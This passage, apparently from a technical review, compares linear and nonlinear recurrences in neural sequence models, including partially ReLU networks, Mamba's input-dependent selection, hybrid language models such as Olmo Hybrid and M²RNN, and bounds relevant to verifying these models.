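where s_t is the input and h is a bias. The function Φ applies ReLU to the last P units and leaves the others unchanged. The diagonal matrix A gives each nonlinear unit an additional linear link to its own previous value. With P = 0 this is a fixed linear recurrence, and with P = M every unit is nonlinear.

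Each of the P ReLUs is either active or inactive, which gives 2^P combinations, and within each combination the update is a linear map plus a constant. Recording which ReLUs are active therefore shows when a trained network switches from one linear rule to another.

The encoders can make up for a lack of nonlinearity in the recurrence, but the readout cannot, because it is linear. For film reviews, a small nonlinear network processes the word vectors before they reach the recurrence, and images and sound first pass through convolutional layers. On those tasks, setting P = 0 makes the recurrence linear, but the model as a whole is still nonlinear.

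Three tasks without such encoders show the largest differences. The table gives results for networks with 50 units.

| Task | No nonlinear units | 3 nonlinear units | 50 nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 8 symbols after 200 steps (accuracy) | 58% | 92% | 39% |
| Add two marked numbers (mean squared error) | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Follow a rule set by an earlier cue (accuracy) | about 50% | about 95% | about 95% |

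In the addition task, the network reads a stream of random numbers, two of which are marked, and must output the sum of those two. Brenner and Koppe prove that a linear recurrence cannot do this, because it gives the number at each position a fixed weight, whether or not that number is marked. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 and the marks fall in the first 50 of 100 steps, the best linear predictor has an error of about 0.16, compared with 0.167 for always answering 1. The trained linear networks therefore did about as well as linear networks can.

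One ReLU is enough to solve the task. If x is the number and m is 1 when it is marked and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(x + m − 1) equals x for marked numbers and 0 for the rest, and a linear unit can add up the results. The trained networks learned a different solution, in which the state drifts steadily and the nonlinear units make it jump at each marked number. Networks with only one nonlinear unit often failed to learn the task, so a few spare units seem to help training.

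In the cue task, the first input, the cue, determines whether the network should report the sign of the sum of the later inputs or the opposite sign. This is the same problem as "not good" and "not bad". Linear networks do no better than guessing, but a network with one linear unit and one ReLU unit reached 96 per cent accuracy. The cue moved the ReLU unit into its active or inactive range, which reversed the direction in which the linear unit accumulated evidence.

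Copying is different, because a linear recurrence can represent this version of the task exactly. Suppose 32 units form a ring of eight slots, with four units per slot to mark which of the four symbols it holds. Each new symbol enters the first slot, and at every step each slot passes its contents to the next. After any fixed delay, the symbols arrive one after another at the same slot, where a linear readout can recover them in order. The score of 58 per cent therefore reflects a failure of training rather than a limit on what the network can represent. Brenner and Koppe acknowledge that linear solutions exist but consider them fragile. Their linear networks scored between 40 and 70 per cent regardless of the number of units or the strength of regularisation. The fully nonlinear networks were also hard to train, with highly irregular loss curves.

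In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, networks with 100 nonlinear units did not perform significantly better than networks with none. The state moved almost entirely along one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, adding up evidence from words such as "worst" and "terrible". The word vectors already distinguish good words from bad ones, so the recurrence only has to add up the evidence. On handwritten digits and spoken commands, making some units nonlinear helped modestly, but making all of them nonlinear reduced accuracy.

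Other tasks needed more nonlinear units. A network with linear recurrence trained on 11 small decision tasks together solved only two, and a single nonlinear unit improved performance on nearly all the others. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units beat fully nonlinear ones, but with 500 examples the fully nonlinear networks were best. The SCAN benchmark tests whether a network can translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An encoder reads the command and a decoder produces the actions, each with 128 units. Networks with linear recurrence got 20 to 30 per cent of the sequences right, and those with 32 nonlinear units in each part got more than 99.9 per cent right. Networks with a linear encoder still reached 99 per cent if the decoder had enough nonlinear units, but those with a linear decoder stayed below 80 per cent.

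Brenner and Koppe designed their networks to be easier to interpret and did not try to verify them, but using fewer ReLUs would also make verification easier. Unrolling a network with three ReLUs for 100 steps gives 300 ReLUs, as many as in each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified. A network with 50 ReLUs per step would give 5,000.

One of the paper's results conflicts with its proof. An S4 model described as fully linear solved the addition task with an error of about 0.001, and Brenner and Koppe attribute this success to the model's multiple layers. But a stack of linear recurrences is also a linear recurrence, so the proof still applies. Some nonlinear component, such as layer normalisation, probably remained in the model.

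### Why a fixed recurrence cannot skip noise

In the copying task above, the delay is always the same. Selective copying varies the delay by placing the symbols at random positions among blanks. The model must reproduce the symbols in order and ignore the blanks.

In a fixed recurrence, a blank may add nothing to the state, but the transition matrix still acts on everything already stored. Suppose one unit divides its state by 10 at every step and then adds the new symbol, with blanks counting as 0. A second unit does the same for symbols but leaves its state unchanged at a blank.

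| Sequence | Same factor at every step | State unchanged at blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 7, blank, 3 | 3.07 | 3.7 |
| 7, 3, blank | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The second unit stores the same number for both sequences, while the first also stores the position of every blank. Later nonlinear layers could in principle correct for the blanks in sequences of limited length, but they would have to handle every possible spacing. Ten symbols can be placed among 100 blanks in about 47 trillion ways, not counting the choice of symbols.

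*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compares S4 with S6, the recurrence that Mamba uses, in which the parameters depend on the input. In the simplest case, S6 has the update h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, where the current input determines the gate g_t. The state stays the same when g_t is 0, and the input replaces it when g_t is 1. The paper tests each recurrence alone and inside two larger designs that also multiply signals together at each position.

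| Design around the recurrence | S4 | S6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 99.8% |

Each row changes only the recurrence, so input dependence helps. Multiplication outside the recurrence also helps, but much less, because it cannot stop a blank from shifting what is already in memory. But the comparison does not isolate the transition matrix, since the input also determines how S6 writes to and reads from its state. Gu and Dao attribute the improvement mainly to the step size, which controls both forgetting and writing.

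The second test was associative recall. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, the model should predict "Potter". Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens. Mamba then solved the task perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other model in the comparison worked beyond twice the training length.

These results date from 2023, and later tests show that Mamba's selection is limited. In ordinary selective copying, a model can recognise a blank from that token alone. *KOSS* (2025) adds distractors that look like real symbols but should be ignored. At the hardest setting, with 50 per cent interference, Mamba's accuracy was 13.5 per cent and S4's was 17.2 per cent, so input dependence no longer gave an advantage. The paper's model, which uses both its stored state and the input to decide what to keep, reached 79.2 per cent.

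*Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) compares gates that depend on the input with gates that depend on the state. It describes selective copying as a natural test for input gates, because the token largely determines whether to store it. In tasks where the decision depends on what came before, models with state gates succeeded and models with only input gates failed. But a recurrence whose gate depends on its own state is no longer linear.

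Stacking layers is another way to work around the restrictions. A fixed recurrence can store the last few tokens, and a nonlinear layer can then use them to control what the next recurrence receives. This may explain how a two-layer Mamba model performed associative recall even though each gate depends only on its current input. The second layer's input already contains information about earlier tokens. *Geometric SSM* (2025) presents time-invariant models designed for selective tasks. One of its tests uses a trigger several tokens long, which a mechanism that depends only on the current token cannot recognise.

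Recall also depends on the size of the state, which has to hold all the pairs at once. *Mamba*'s million-token result was for a vocabulary of only 16 tokens. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) proves that Mamba can recall many pairs with smaller dimensions than an earlier construction, which used one state dimension for every possible key.

### Smooth signals and forecasts

Input dependence is less useful when a sequence has no irrelevant inputs to skip. The review *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) concludes that input dependence corrects a specific weakness and adds less on smooth signals with long-range structure, where S4 and its relatives already do well. A fixed recurrence also has a computational advantage, because its weights are the same at every position and a computer can therefore calculate the output for a whole sequence at once, as a convolution.

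Input dependence can also make a model worse. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) reports a test in which S4D, whose recurrence is fixed, performed well in every setting, while S6 failed badly in some. The paper also proves that S6 becomes less stable to train than S4D as inputs get larger or longer. In S6, an input changes both what enters the state and how much of the old state is kept, so an unusually large input can disturb both.

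Forecasting is another area where linear models have been hard to beat. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng and colleagues found that one-layer linear models predicted nine standard datasets better than the transformer forecasters of the time. That comparison is now history, since it covered only the transformers available then, but there is a simple reason why linear forecasters can do well. Suppose hourly electricity use consists of a daily cycle plus a steady upward trend. Then

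y_t = y_(t-1) + y_(t-24) − y_(t-25)

holds exactly. The forecast takes the latest value and adds the change that occurred at the same hour the day before. No nonlinear function is needed, and a fixed recurrence that stores the last 25 values can compute it.

The forecaster's weights are 1, 1 and −1, so if every stored reading may be wrong by up to d, these errors can shift the next forecast by up to 3d in either direction. A linear forecaster is less suitable when one variable changes the effect of another. For example, an extra degree of heat raises electricity use in summer, when people cool their homes, but lowers it in winter, when they heat them.

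### Recurrent layers in the language models of 2026

Large language models that use linear recurrences now usually combine them with attention, which lets a transformer look up earlier tokens directly. Attention keeps a record of every token, which makes recall easy, but its memory use grows with the length of the text, while a recurrence has a state of fixed size.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.0-billion-parameter model to compare with Olmo 3, a 6.8-billion-parameter transformer. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers, which multiply DeltaNet's input-dependent transition matrix by a decay factor between 0 and 1. Olmo Hybrid allows negative eigenvalues in these layers, as Grazzi and colleagues recommend, whereas Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without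 allowing negative eigenvalues.

During training on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. The first four rows below give scores after a second training stage. The last row gives scores on RULER, a test that uses long texts, after further training on such texts.

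| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The hybrid's best RULER score is 85.0, but that version uses a different method from Olmo 3 to adapt to long texts. With the same method, the hybrid's gain over Olmo 3 is 6 points instead of 14. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scores higher, with 95.8 against 92.8.

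The comparison is cleaner after the first training stage, because the second used a larger batch size and somewhat different data. After the first stage, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering.

Merrill and colleagues attribute the gains to expressive power. They prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone, and they offer a theory of why this added power should also make learning more efficient on unrelated tasks. The large experiment cannot confirm that explanation by itself, because swapping the layers changes much more than expressive power. It also has no version with a fixed transition matrix, so it doesn't measure how much that restriction hurts performance.

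Siems and colleagues ran a narrower test that isolates one property, the range of the eigenvalues. They compared models of equal size on their Python sessions with shuffled variables. DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 learned the task and still worked on longer sessions in all five runs. DeltaNet with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 did not learn it reliably, and neither did a transformer. Siems and colleagues add that such improvements have so far brought only modest gains on real-world tasks.

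### Putting nonlinearity back into the recurrence

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, take the opposite approach to a linear recurrence and apply tanh to the state at every step. Each state H is a matrix, and the update is

Z_t = tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_tᵀ), H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) Z_t

The transition matrix W is fixed. The input sets the vectors k_t and v_t, which determine what to write, and the forget gate f_t, a number between 0 and 1.

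The models have either 410 million or 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The table gives results for the larger models, which are mixtures of experts that use only 1.1 billion parameters for each token. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The hybrids have one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers.

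| Model | Perplexity (Wikitext) | Average accuracy | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 61.8% | 45.5% |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 65.2% | 41.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 64.3% | 42.2% |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 65.2% | 37.9% |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 13.10 | 65.0% | 55.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 13.51 | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| M²RNN hybrid | 13.00 | 65.6% | 55.6% |

Without attention, the nonlinear recurrence predicts text about as well as the linear ones but is worse at retrieval. Mishra and colleagues attribute its weaker retrieval to the size of its state, which is a third of Gated DeltaNet's. They argue that in hybrids, attention handles retrieval and the nonlinear recurrence can contribute its greater expressive power. The M²RNN hybrid's perplexity is 0.5 points lower than the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's, but only 0.1 points lower than that of the Mamba-2 hybrid, whose recurrence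 is linear and diagonal. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the gain to the nonlinearity.

The paper makes a stronger case that older nonlinear networks performed poorly because their states were small. At 410 million parameters, a plain recurrent network with 1,360 state values had a perplexity of 33.45. Adding a forget gate lowered this to 26.95, expanding the state to 86,016 values lowered it to 26.41, and doing both lowered it to 22.97. All four versions apply tanh inside the recurrence.

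Replacing a single recurrent layer of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid with an M²RNN layer reduced perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and raised the average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 23.1 to 30.4. The same replacement in the Mamba-2 hybrid lowered the LongBench score from 18.8 to 13.1, so one such layer does not consistently help.

Nonlinearity had a clearer effect on state tracking. Mishra and colleagues trained models to compose permutations of three objects on sequences of 128 steps and tested them on up to 512. The nonlinear M²RNN kept its accuracy at or above 99.5 per cent. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues failed to learn the task. A variant that multiplies two DeltaNet matrices per step can represent the solution in theory, but it was nearly perfect only up to 256 steps.

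The main drawback is speed, because a computer has to apply each tanh in turn, whereas it can process many steps of a linear recurrence in parallel. A model with only one M²RNN layer trained at most 6 per cent slower than the Gated DeltaNet hybrid on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens split across eight processors, adding one such layer to the Mamba-2 hybrid reduced training speed by about a quarter.

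Neither paper reports a verified bound on its model's outputs. However, M²RNN's update keeps every entry of the recurrent state H_t between −1 and 1 for any model size and input length, apart from rounding. This is because the state starts at zero and each H_t is a weighted average of the previous state and Z_t, whose entries all lie between −1 and 1. This bound rules out overflow in the recurrent state, but it does not limit how much changing a word can alter the answer.

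The recurrent models with certified robustness or gain bounds described earlier are far smaller than Olmo Hybrid. Thapliyal's certified toxic-comment classifier has eight state units. The L2RU models with a prescribed gain have about 1,400 trainable parameters, and Olmo Hybrid has about five million times as many.
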